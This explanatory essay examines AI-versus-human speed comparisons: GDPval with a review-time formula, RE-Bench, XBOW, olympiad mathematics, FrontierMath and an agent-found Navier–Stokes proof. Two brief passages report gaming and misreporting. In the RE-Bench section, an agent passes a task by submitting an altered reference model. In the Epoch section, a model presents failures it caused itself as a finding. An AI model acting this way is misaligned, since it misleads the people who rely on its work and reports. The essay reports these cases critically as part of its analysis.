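GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI does office work, also relies on people's estimates of human time, but those people were describing tasks from their own jobs. It produced one of the best-known speed claims of 2025, that AI models finish such work about a hundred times faster than experts. The GDPval paper also calculates how much of that advantage remains when a person has to check the result, a calculation that few speed claims include.

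### The tasks and the experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, these are the occupations that consist mainly of work on a computer and whose workers earn the most in total. They include lawyers, accountants, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

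Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work, which serves as the human baseline. Other experts reviewed the tasks for realism and clarity. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, so the baseline is probably well above what a typical office worker would produce.

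The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, and others in the same occupation checked these times and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the times could still be too high or too low. The times averaged 404 minutes, or almost seven hours, for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public and used for its main results.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI's impact is concentrated in a few of them. Their own test covers areas such as chip design and cybersecurity. Those areas suit a test that tracks the most advanced models, but a broad sample is better for measuring how much time AI saves in ordinary office work.

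Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the 220 tasks by comparing the AI's work with the expert's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, one of the models, occasionally referred to itself by name. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of them.

### A hundred times faster

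OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the test, said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It immediately added that these figures cover only the model's running time and the price of using it, and leave out "the human oversight, iteration, and integration steps" that a workplace needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* included this caveat, but the headline of Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper* omitted it.

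The paper gives separate figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-5, the newest of them, was 90 times as fast as the experts and cost 1/474 as much. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time. A program that instantly returned a blank page would have an even higher speed ratio, so the ratio should only compare work that meets the same quality threshold.

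### The same work with review

Patwardhan and colleagues then imagine an expert who gives each task to a model, checks the output, and does the whole job personally if the output isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert needs for the job, and w the chance that the output is acceptable. The expected time per task is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

The expert always spends the first two amounts of time, but the third only when the model fails. Dividing H by the total gives the speed ratio with review included.

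In a hypothetical job, a person needs 400 minutes and a model needs four, but checking the model's work takes another 100. Without the review, the model is 100 times as fast as the person.

| Chance the output is acceptable | Expected minutes | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 504 | 0.8 |
| 26% | 400 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 304 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 184 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 104 | 3.8 |

Even a model that never fails cannot exceed a ratio of 3.8, because somebody still spends 100 minutes checking its work. A faster model would hardly help, since at an 80% success rate the ratio would still round to 2.2 even if the model answered instantly. Below a 26% success rate, using the model wastes time, because the checking takes longer than the successes save. The break-even rate is (M + R) / H, so a job that is quick to do but slow to check needs a very reliable model.

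For the real tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues measured review time with software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. Review took 109 minutes on average. They counted an output as acceptable only if the grader preferred it to the expert's version, so ties counted as failures.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Ratio without review | One try, then redo | Unlimited tries |
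|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

When the expert tries the model once and reviews its output, GPT-5's ratio falls from 90 to 1.12, a saving of about 44 minutes on a task of almost seven hours. Including review completely reverses the ranking of the four models, and GPT-4o, the fastest without review, makes the expert slower.

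In the last column, the expert keeps asking the model for new versions until one is acceptable. That takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5.

This column assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that misunderstood a request may well misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second try would then never help, and an expert who allowed two tries per task would get a ratio of 0.94. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a real user would correct the instructions after a failure and get quicker at checking, so later tries could also go better than the first.

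### How solid the 1.12 is

A small error in the human time can wipe out a gain of 12%, though it would hardly affect a ratio of 90. If the experts overstated their times by 50%, the true average is 269 minutes and GPT-5's ratio with one try drops to 0.97. The paper gives two averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes in the speed calculation and 9.49 hours in a summary of the tasks. Using the longer one would raise the ratio to about 1.24.

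The calculation also favours the models by multiplying the average failure rate (61% for GPT-5) by the average task time. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks grew longer, so the tasks that people have to redo are longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 700 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are close to those in the paper, but the redone work averages 277 minutes per task instead of 244, and the ratio is 1.02.

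A real reviewer will not catch every fault. Two expert GDPval graders who judged the same output agreed only about 71% of the time, even though they had a human version to compare it with, which an office worker checking a model's report does not have.

Careless checking raises the ratio this formula gives. In the invented example with w at 80%, a reviewer who misses a quarter of the bad outputs has fewer jobs to redo, so the ratio rises from 2.2 to 2.4 even though 5% of all the finished work is now faulty. If each missed fault later takes 40 hours to fix, the ratio falls to 1.4. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left disastrous mistakes out of the calculation. Experts who examined the outputs on which GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most one or two in every hundred outputs overall, but a single wrong diagnosis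 or piece of fraudulent advice could do harm that far outweighs the 44 minutes saved on each task.

The comparison also leaves out the time someone spends writing the request. GDPval's requests are thorough. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. An employee who wants results as good as those in GDPval therefore has to write equally thorough instructions. A human colleague would also need instructions, but could ask questions along the way.

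### The case for a larger saving

Other assumptions bias the comparison against the models. One is that the expert throws away every failed output and starts again. Many of GPT-5's losses came from bad formatting, such as black squares in PDF files, which a person can fix without redoing the analysis. If repairs took half as long as doing the job from scratch, GPT-5's ratio would be 1.7.

An output can also lose to the work of an expert with 14 years' experience and still be good enough to use. The experts who examined GPT-5's losses most often called them "acceptable but subpar". They rated roughly 29% bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's version was better. Even if every comparison that GPT-5 didn't win counts as a loss, this suggests that only about 18% of its outputs were unusable:

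0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 0.18

Setting w to 82% raises the ratio to about 2.2. This is a fair estimate for an office that needs only adequate work, but it no longer compares work of equal quality, because the expert's version was often better.

The formula also includes no time for reviewing human work, although a supervisor would often check it. If checking added 109 minutes to every piece of human work, including jobs redone after a failure, GPT-5's one-try ratio would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

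The estimate of review time may be too high. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request, study its files, compare at least two versions and justify their choice, whereas someone who assigned the task would already know what it was about. Software could also do some of the checking. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between the experts themselves. But it was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, where a company would most want it to be reliable.

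Better models and quicker review would together make a big difference. The first row below uses the paper's figures for GPT-5, and the others change them one or two at a time:

| Acceptable outputs | Review time | Model time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 109 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 |
| 82% | 109 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 2.2 |
| 82% | 55 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 3.1 |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 7.4 |
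| 95% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 4.2 |

The last row is there because newer models can work for much longer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. Neither figure comes from GDPval, but at 45 minutes a task the headline ratio of 90 would fall to 9. The expert doesn't have to wait while the model works, though, and if we count only the expert's labour, the ratio in the last row would be 8. A slower model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore save more of people's time.

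Companies can also choose which tasks to give to a model. OpenAI expected savings especially on tasks where models are strong, and the formula supports this, because an office that avoids tasks below the break-even point loses nothing on them. But someone first has to identify those tasks, and win rates differed widely between occupations.

### Epoch's test on its own work

A high value of w can't be taken for granted in practice, even with the models of late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on the work its employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee.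 It got one attempt and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one experiment, Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

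In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task either. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

Epoch's results look much worse than GDPval's, even though its models were about a year newer. However, the two tests measure different things. A GDPval output wins if a grader prefers it to one expert's version, whatever its faults. Epoch's standard is absolute, so an output with one serious fault fails. Epoch's models also had to find some of the context themselves, whereas GDPval's requests include most of it.

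Epoch's result can go into the same formula, although it measures quality and not speed. If no output is acceptable, w is zero, and GDPval's times for GPT-5 give a ratio of 0.78, so the expert would have been quicker without the model. This assumes that the expert redoes the whole task each time. An expert who could repair a draft in a fifth of the time the job takes would be about twice as fast with the model as without it. An output that meets 82% of the requirements might be that easy to repair, but it could take much longer if the remaining 18% includes the reasoning behind the conclusions.

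Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the selection somewhat disadvantages the models. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

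## The RE-Bench research tasks: how the winner depends on the time allowed

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research tasks and the same number of hours, and METR recorded how their scores rose with time. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

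Those were 2024 models, and newer ones do far better. But the result shows how much a comparison can depend on the time allowed.

### The tasks and the people

Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, described RE-Bench's seven tasks in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded in December 2024. In one task, Optimize LLM Foundry, participants receive a working script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data). They have to make the script run faster without changing what it does. Automatic tests check the resulting model, but one agent met the task's criteria without any training by handing in an altered copy of the reference model.

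In the other tasks, participants write fast low-level code for a GPU, repair a language model whose input layer METR scrambled, and build a language model without using division or exponentiation. They also predict the best settings for a large model from experiments on small ones, train a small model to answer questions, and get GPT-3.5 to solve programming puzzles.

METR converts each result to a common scale:

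score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting solution is the working code that everyone receives. The task's designer wrote the reference solution, typically spending between a few days and a week on it. In the script task, the starting version takes 300 seconds and scores 0, while the reference version takes 94 seconds and scores 1. Scripts faster than that score above 1. The first improvements are the easiest, so going from 0.8 to 1 usually takes more skill than going from 0 to 0.2.

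The human baseline consists of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional experience in machine learning, according to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR recruited them from its staff's professional contacts, its job applicants and graduate schools, and matched them to tasks in their specialties. They could search the internet and use chatbots. Parikh thought the best people in the world might do substantially better, including some at leading AI companies whom METR could not recruit.

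### Faster than experts, and slower

The experts got little done in the first two hours, because they spent most of that time studying the problem and reading about possible approaches. An agent would write a solution within three minutes and had often made some progress after 15. The experts' reading helped them later, while the agents tended to get stuck repeating their first idea.

This makes the fourfold lead at two hours less impressive than it sounds. A person who spends two hours understanding a problem and changes nothing scores zero, and such scores pull the human average toward zero, which inflates the ratio. The instructions may also have widened the gap. METR asked people to get a good score within two hours and the best possible score by eight, and it acknowledges that pursuing both goals may have hurt their results at both points. Someone with only two hours would probably have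 read less and started coding sooner.

The invented scores below follow the same pattern as METR's results:

| Total hours | Agents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Agents reach a quality threshold of 0.40 in two hours and experts reach it in four, so the agents are twice as fast. At a threshold of 0.60, agents need 32 hours and experts need eight, so the agents take four times as long. There is no speed ratio at 0.90 because the agents never reach it. Both ratios are accurate, so a company or a critic could truthfully cite whichever one supports their case.

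Something similar happened in the real data. Parikh said that agents with 64 hours came close to what experts achieved in eight, but were still somewhat behind. The speed ratio at the experts' eight-hour score was therefore below 8/64, or 0.125. Extra hours added so little to the agents' scores that the experts' small lead in points at eight hours amounted to a very large lead in time.

### Nobody worked for 32 hours

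METR built the longer budgets out of shorter attempts. To get a human score for 32 hours, it took the best result from four different experts who had each worked for eight hours. It repeated this with many random samples of experts and averaged the results. For agents, it could split the time into much shorter runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in half-hour runs, so its score for an eight-hour budget was the best of 16 runs, each started from scratch. OpenAI's o1-preview did better with two-hour runs.

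Restarting helped the agents a great deal. Parikh said that 16 short runs did much better than a single run of eight hours. If each run has a chance p of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each half-hour run has a 10% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 16 will succeed 81% of the time. But if a solution takes three hours of connected work, no number of half-hour runs will produce it. This would explain why the agents gained quickly at first and slowly later.

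It is less clear whether the method helps or hurts the human score. One person working for four days could build on the first day's work, which four people working separately cannot do. But a group of four is more likely to include somebody exceptional. METR warns that its figures beyond eight hours may not show how well people would do with more time.

Taking the best attempt is only fair if the participant can tell which attempt that is. In most RE-Bench tasks, people and agents can check their score whenever they like. In the task about predicting settings, the score is hidden, and a model can do well with a lucky guess. METR therefore left that task out when it tested DeepSeek-R1.

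Most office work has no visible score either, so a person would have to compare the drafts. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, reviewing 16 drafts to choose the best would take about 29 hours.

### What equal hours leave unequal

RE-Bench compares total human labour time with total agent-hours. This is stricter than most speed claims, in which running many copies at once counts in the AI's favour. With enough machines, 64 half-hour runs take half an hour of wall-clock time, while four experts working side by side take eight hours. On that measure, the agents of 2024 produced about half the experts' score in a sixteenth of the time, so someone with an urgent deadline might reasonably have chosen them.

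Agents also read and type much faster than people, so they make many more attempts in an hour. Giving both the same number of hours doesn't correct for this, nor does it need to, since speed is part of what the test measures.

Familiarity with the task matters more. The experts knew their field but had never seen the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with the people who maintained the code on a small set of problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them. The RE-Bench experts were in a similar position to the contractors. A researcher who had worked with the same script for months could have skipped most of the reading, and might well have beaten the agents at two hours too.

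Parikh said METR held time equal, rather than money, mainly because it was simpler. An average eight-hour agent run used $123 worth of tokens, while a person was paid about $1,855, or 15 times as much. Both also needed GPUs. If each used six, at $2 an hour per GPU, that would add $96 to both sides and bring the totals to $219 and $1,951. The price of eight expert hours would then have bought about 71 agent hours. Agents with 64 hours came close to the experts' eight-hour score, so agents and experts would have done roughly equally well for the same money.

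### Newer models

In the same interview, Parikh said he would not be very surprised if agents drew level with people at eight hours by the end of 2025. METR later reused the tasks to calculate its time horizon, which rates tasks by how long people need for them. For that purpose, as Kwa and colleagues explain, a run counts as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* has compiled the results from METR's published logs:

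| Model | Runs that reached the experts' eight-hour average |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Perhaps half of the experts' attempts would pass this test, since the threshold is their average. By that standard, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about level with the experts, and Opus 4.6 was well ahead a few months later. The Stanford page doesn't give the runs' time limits, so a speed ratio can't be calculated from these figures. The samples are also small, and the 97% could be 38 successes in 39 runs.

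Google has published scores for the 32-hour budget, where experts had been furthest ahead. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), each model gets 16 two-hour attempts at five of the seven tasks. The best attempt counts, except on the task with the hidden score, where the company averages the attempts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04, and its successor scored 1.27, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The newer model cut the fine-tuning script's running time to 47 seconds, half that of the human reference solution.

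In 2024, the experts scored roughly twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. The agents' best average was around 0.6 even with 64 hours, so the experts' 32-hour score was probably no higher than about 1.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore about level with them at 32 hours, or slightly ahead, though the averages cover different sets of tasks. It benefited from the repeated attempts. Gemini 3 Pro reached the experts' eight-hour average in only 35% of the runs in METR's logs, but its best of 16 attempts beat the reference solution on average.

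Experts therefore no longer overtake the best models between two and eight hours, as they did the original agents. *K-Bench* (August 2026), a test of AI agents on scientists' requests, still describes RE-Bench's agents as falling behind at eight hours, which is true only of the original results. Experts might overtake today's models given several weeks, but RE-Bench has no human data for anything close to that long.

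The human baseline is also out of date. Google DeepMind compares its models with the experts' scores from 2024, when the experts had only that year's chatbots to help them. Experts with today's agents would surely score higher, although much of the improvement would come from the agents.

### XBOW's 28 minutes against 40 hours

In another comparison from 2024, people also had a fixed number of hours. XBOW, which sells software that tests websites for security weaknesses, hired five professional testers to attempt 104 new practice challenges, and its own program attempted the same set without human help. The most senior tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years' experience, solved 85%. XBOW's program also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The company later treated the hours it had given the testers as the time they had needed.

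In most respects this was a good test. Both sides faced the same challenges, each with a clear criterion for success, and the solutions were not online. The human baseline included one very strong expert, Muttis, who got the same score as the program. He did better than the program on the hardest challenges, while the program beat all five people on the easy and medium ones.

XBOW first writes that the testers "were given 40 hours to solve as many benchmarks as possible", which makes 40 hours the time allowed. A few paragraphs later, it writes that they "needed 40 hours", as if that were the time they took. XBOW published no finishing time for any tester.

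Muttis took at most 40 hours to reach 85%. He may have solved his last challenge in the final hour, or on the second day and then spent the rest of the week on the 16 or so he didn't solve. The other four would have needed more than 40 hours to reach 85%, since the best of them solved only 59% in that time.

The program's 28 minutes are also hard to interpret, because XBOW doesn't say how many copies ran at once. Working through the 104 challenges one at a time would have left about 16 seconds for each, so the program almost certainly worked on many in parallel. If it ran one copy per challenge, their combined running time was at most 48.5 hours.

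| Human time | AI time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours allowed | 28 minutes of wall-clock time | 86 |
| 20 hours, if Muttis reached 85% halfway through | 28 minutes of wall-clock time | 43 |
| 40 hours allowed | at most 48.5 agent-hours | at least 0.8 |

Even if Muttis had reached his final score in ten hours, the program would still have been 21 times as fast. But 86 is the highest ratio consistent with what XBOW published about him, and the company has repeated it as a measurement. Its chief executive, Oege de Moor, said in Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* that "the human took 40 hours". By March 2026, XBOW (2026) was describing the week as a "40-hour manual assessment" that its program had matched in 28 minutes.

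If XBOW has a record of when each tester solved each challenge, it could replace the 40 hours with measured solution times. It could also plot everyone's score against time, as METR did, and show how many challenges Muttis had solved after a day.

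## Mathematics: contest time limits and large numbers of agents

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students, have much less time than XBOW's testers did. They work alone with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. AI companies have tried their systems on the same problems every year since 2024, at first without keeping to the time limit.

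### The olympiad with and without a time limit

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others. Students had at most 4.5 hours, and some solved even the hardest of the four. On a problem that took three days, the systems therefore needed at least 16 times as long as the students who solved it.

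Google DeepMind gives an exact time only for the geometry problem, which took 19 seconds. If the other three solutions each took longer than the contest allows, the systems would have scored seven points under contest rules, enough for an honourable mention. People had also translated the problems by hand into a formal language that the systems could process, and one system kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. "Silver-medal standard" therefore describes the systems' points but does not mean they performed under contest conditions. Google DeepMind did disclose the time difference in its announcement, which gives the three days right after the students' 4.5 hours.

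A year later, AI systems no longer needed the extra days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a version of Google's Gemini model solved five problems within the time limit, working from the official wording. It scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

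The time limit restricts only wall-clock time. Google's system explored several possible solutions in parallel, but Luong and Lockhart don't say how many. A hundred copies running for a full session would use 450 agent-hours, while a contestant has 4.5 hours. The system also had a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips on olympiad problems. Contestants study such material beforehand but can't take it into the exam.

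In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Students would also do better if they could do this, just as RE-Bench's agents did better when only their best run counted.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints a thought experiment by Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist. He imagined a team leader who puts the students in a "time acceleration machine", so that months pass for them during the 4.5-hour exam. The leader might also let them work together, give them hints, or quietly withdraw the team if it does badly. Tao argued that students who might not even reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes. He wasn't accusing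 any particular company, but the IMO's president said the organization could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that running many copies is fair because AI systems can do the same in real use. It adds that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao describes. This is a good answer to the question of what a company can get from its computers in an afternoon, but anyone comparing one model's ability with one student's still needs to know how many attempts the model had.

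Scores no longer distinguish the best AI systems from the best students. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks in 2026. Seven of the 666 contestants also got full marks. The companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit answers within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models and said they all scored the full 42 points.

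The human baseline at the IMO consists of exceptional teenagers, not professional mathematicians. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

### FrontierMath: one score and several human baselines

FrontierMath, a test by Epoch AI, goes further than the olympiad. Its questions range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. To find out how people do on it, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Some were outstanding undergraduates, and others had graduate degrees or were working towards doctorates. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and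 could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini model attempted the same questions once.

| | Share solved | Questions solved | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 | AI beats teams of mathematicians |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 | |
| Best team | about 26% | 6 | The best team still beats AI |
| All eight teams pooled | about 35% | 8 | Mathematicians together are well ahead of AI |

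All three headlines accurately describe the same afternoon's results. The model beat the average team by less than one question, so Epoch AI called the two roughly on par. The best team beat the model by only one question.

The pooled score counts a question as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. This gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model one. It also relies on someone being able to pick out the right answer, which was possible here only because Epoch had the answer key. A fairer comparison would pool several runs of the model too. When Epoch later pooled two runs of GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest section, the score rose from 13% to 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

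The average has the opposite fault. Sixteen of the questions were advanced questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had experts in all four fields. The teams were also competing for points rather than the number of questions solved. An advanced question earned two points, a general one earned one, and a team got a bonus point for each field in which it answered at least one question correctly. A team that wanted the $1,000 first prize therefore had good reason to spend time on hard questions it might not finish.

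Epoch AI concluded that the fair human score on these 23 questions was about 20% to 30%, between the average team's score and the pooled score. It then adjusted for difficulty, because 70% of the competition's questions were at research level, compared with 40% of the full test. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of the full test raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, so Epoch suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50% for FrontierMath as a whole.

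Epoch itself doubted this adjustment, because the same method predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full test, but it scored 19%. The easier questions in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%, lower than before the adjustment. The range of 30% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of exactly when AI overtook people.

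The time limit probably held the teams back. A team of five had 4.5 hours, or 22.5 hours of labour, for 23 questions. That is just under an hour of labour per question, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so all 23 would have taken it about two to eight hours one at a time, which isn't clearly faster than a team by the clock. Compared with the 18 to 22.5 hours of labour each team used, the model was about 2 to 12 times as fast for a similar score.

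OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems, which could have helped an OpenAI model. But in a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions as o4-mini. Among the hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro also solved a larger share of those Epoch had withheld from OpenAI (5 of 20) than of those OpenAI could see (3 of 28).

By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to a review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest section alone. The human scores come from a slightly different version of the test. In June 2026, after finding errors, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so some correct answers in 2025 may have been marked wrong. The gap between models and people is much too large for this to explain, since even the most generous human estimate was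 52%. The competition wasn't designed to measure what people could do with a week per problem or with today's AI tools.

### Ten thousand agents and a 90-year-old problem

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, but in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a previously unsolved problem. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of them in 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which engineers use to design aircraft. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

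OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* called it the most important proof an AI model had produced, by a significant margin.

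The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once:

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 / 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 100 agent-years

The 100 years assume work day and night. At 2,000 hours a year, the total equals 440 years of full-time work.

The real total of agent-hours is uncertain and may well be lower. OpenAI first tried all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier ones, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. If the full 10,000 agents worked only for the last 38 hours, the total was 380,000 agent-hours, or about 43 agent-years. OpenAI also reports about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, which is 41 tokens a second per agent on the higher total and 95 on the lower one. Both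 are plausible speeds for a language model, so the token count doesn't show which total is right.

The cost is easier to estimate. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems at $15 million, using public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which agrees with the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. That share would pay about 32 mathematicians for a year, assuming $200,000 each.

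### Why the age of a problem is not a human time

OpenAI wrote that the question had remained unresolved for roughly 90 years, counting from a 1934 result by the mathematician Jean Leray. It didn't present this as the time people had needed. The headline of Puri (2026), in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem*, put the 90 years next to the 88 hours, which invites readers to divide one by the other. (It did at least include the number of agents.) Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* said that the problem had stumped mathematicians for almost 200 years. The ratio depends entirely on the starting date:

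| Starting point | Calendar time to 2026 | Ratio to 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The equations themselves | almost 200 years | about 20,000 |
| Leray's result, 1934 | roughly 90 years | about 9,000 |
| The Millennium Prize, 2000 | 26 years | about 2,600 |
| First serious claim of a singularity for Euler, 2013 | 13 years | about 1,300 |
| Dissertation that introduced the key method, 2021 | 5 years | about 500 |

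None of these is the time people spent on the problem. An open problem's age increases even when nobody is working on it. For most of the 90 years, probably few people were looking for what the agents found. Diego Córdoba, a specialist in these equations at the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

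A problem's age can also understate the work people have done on it. If 50 mathematicians had each spent a quarter of their time on Navier–Stokes for 90 years, they would have put in 1,125 years of full-time work, or 2.25 million hours, about 2.6 times the 880,000 agent-hours. Ten mathematicians each spending a tenth of their time over the same period would have put in 180,000 hours, about a fifth of the agents' total. Both sets of numbers are invented, and nobody has a real count.

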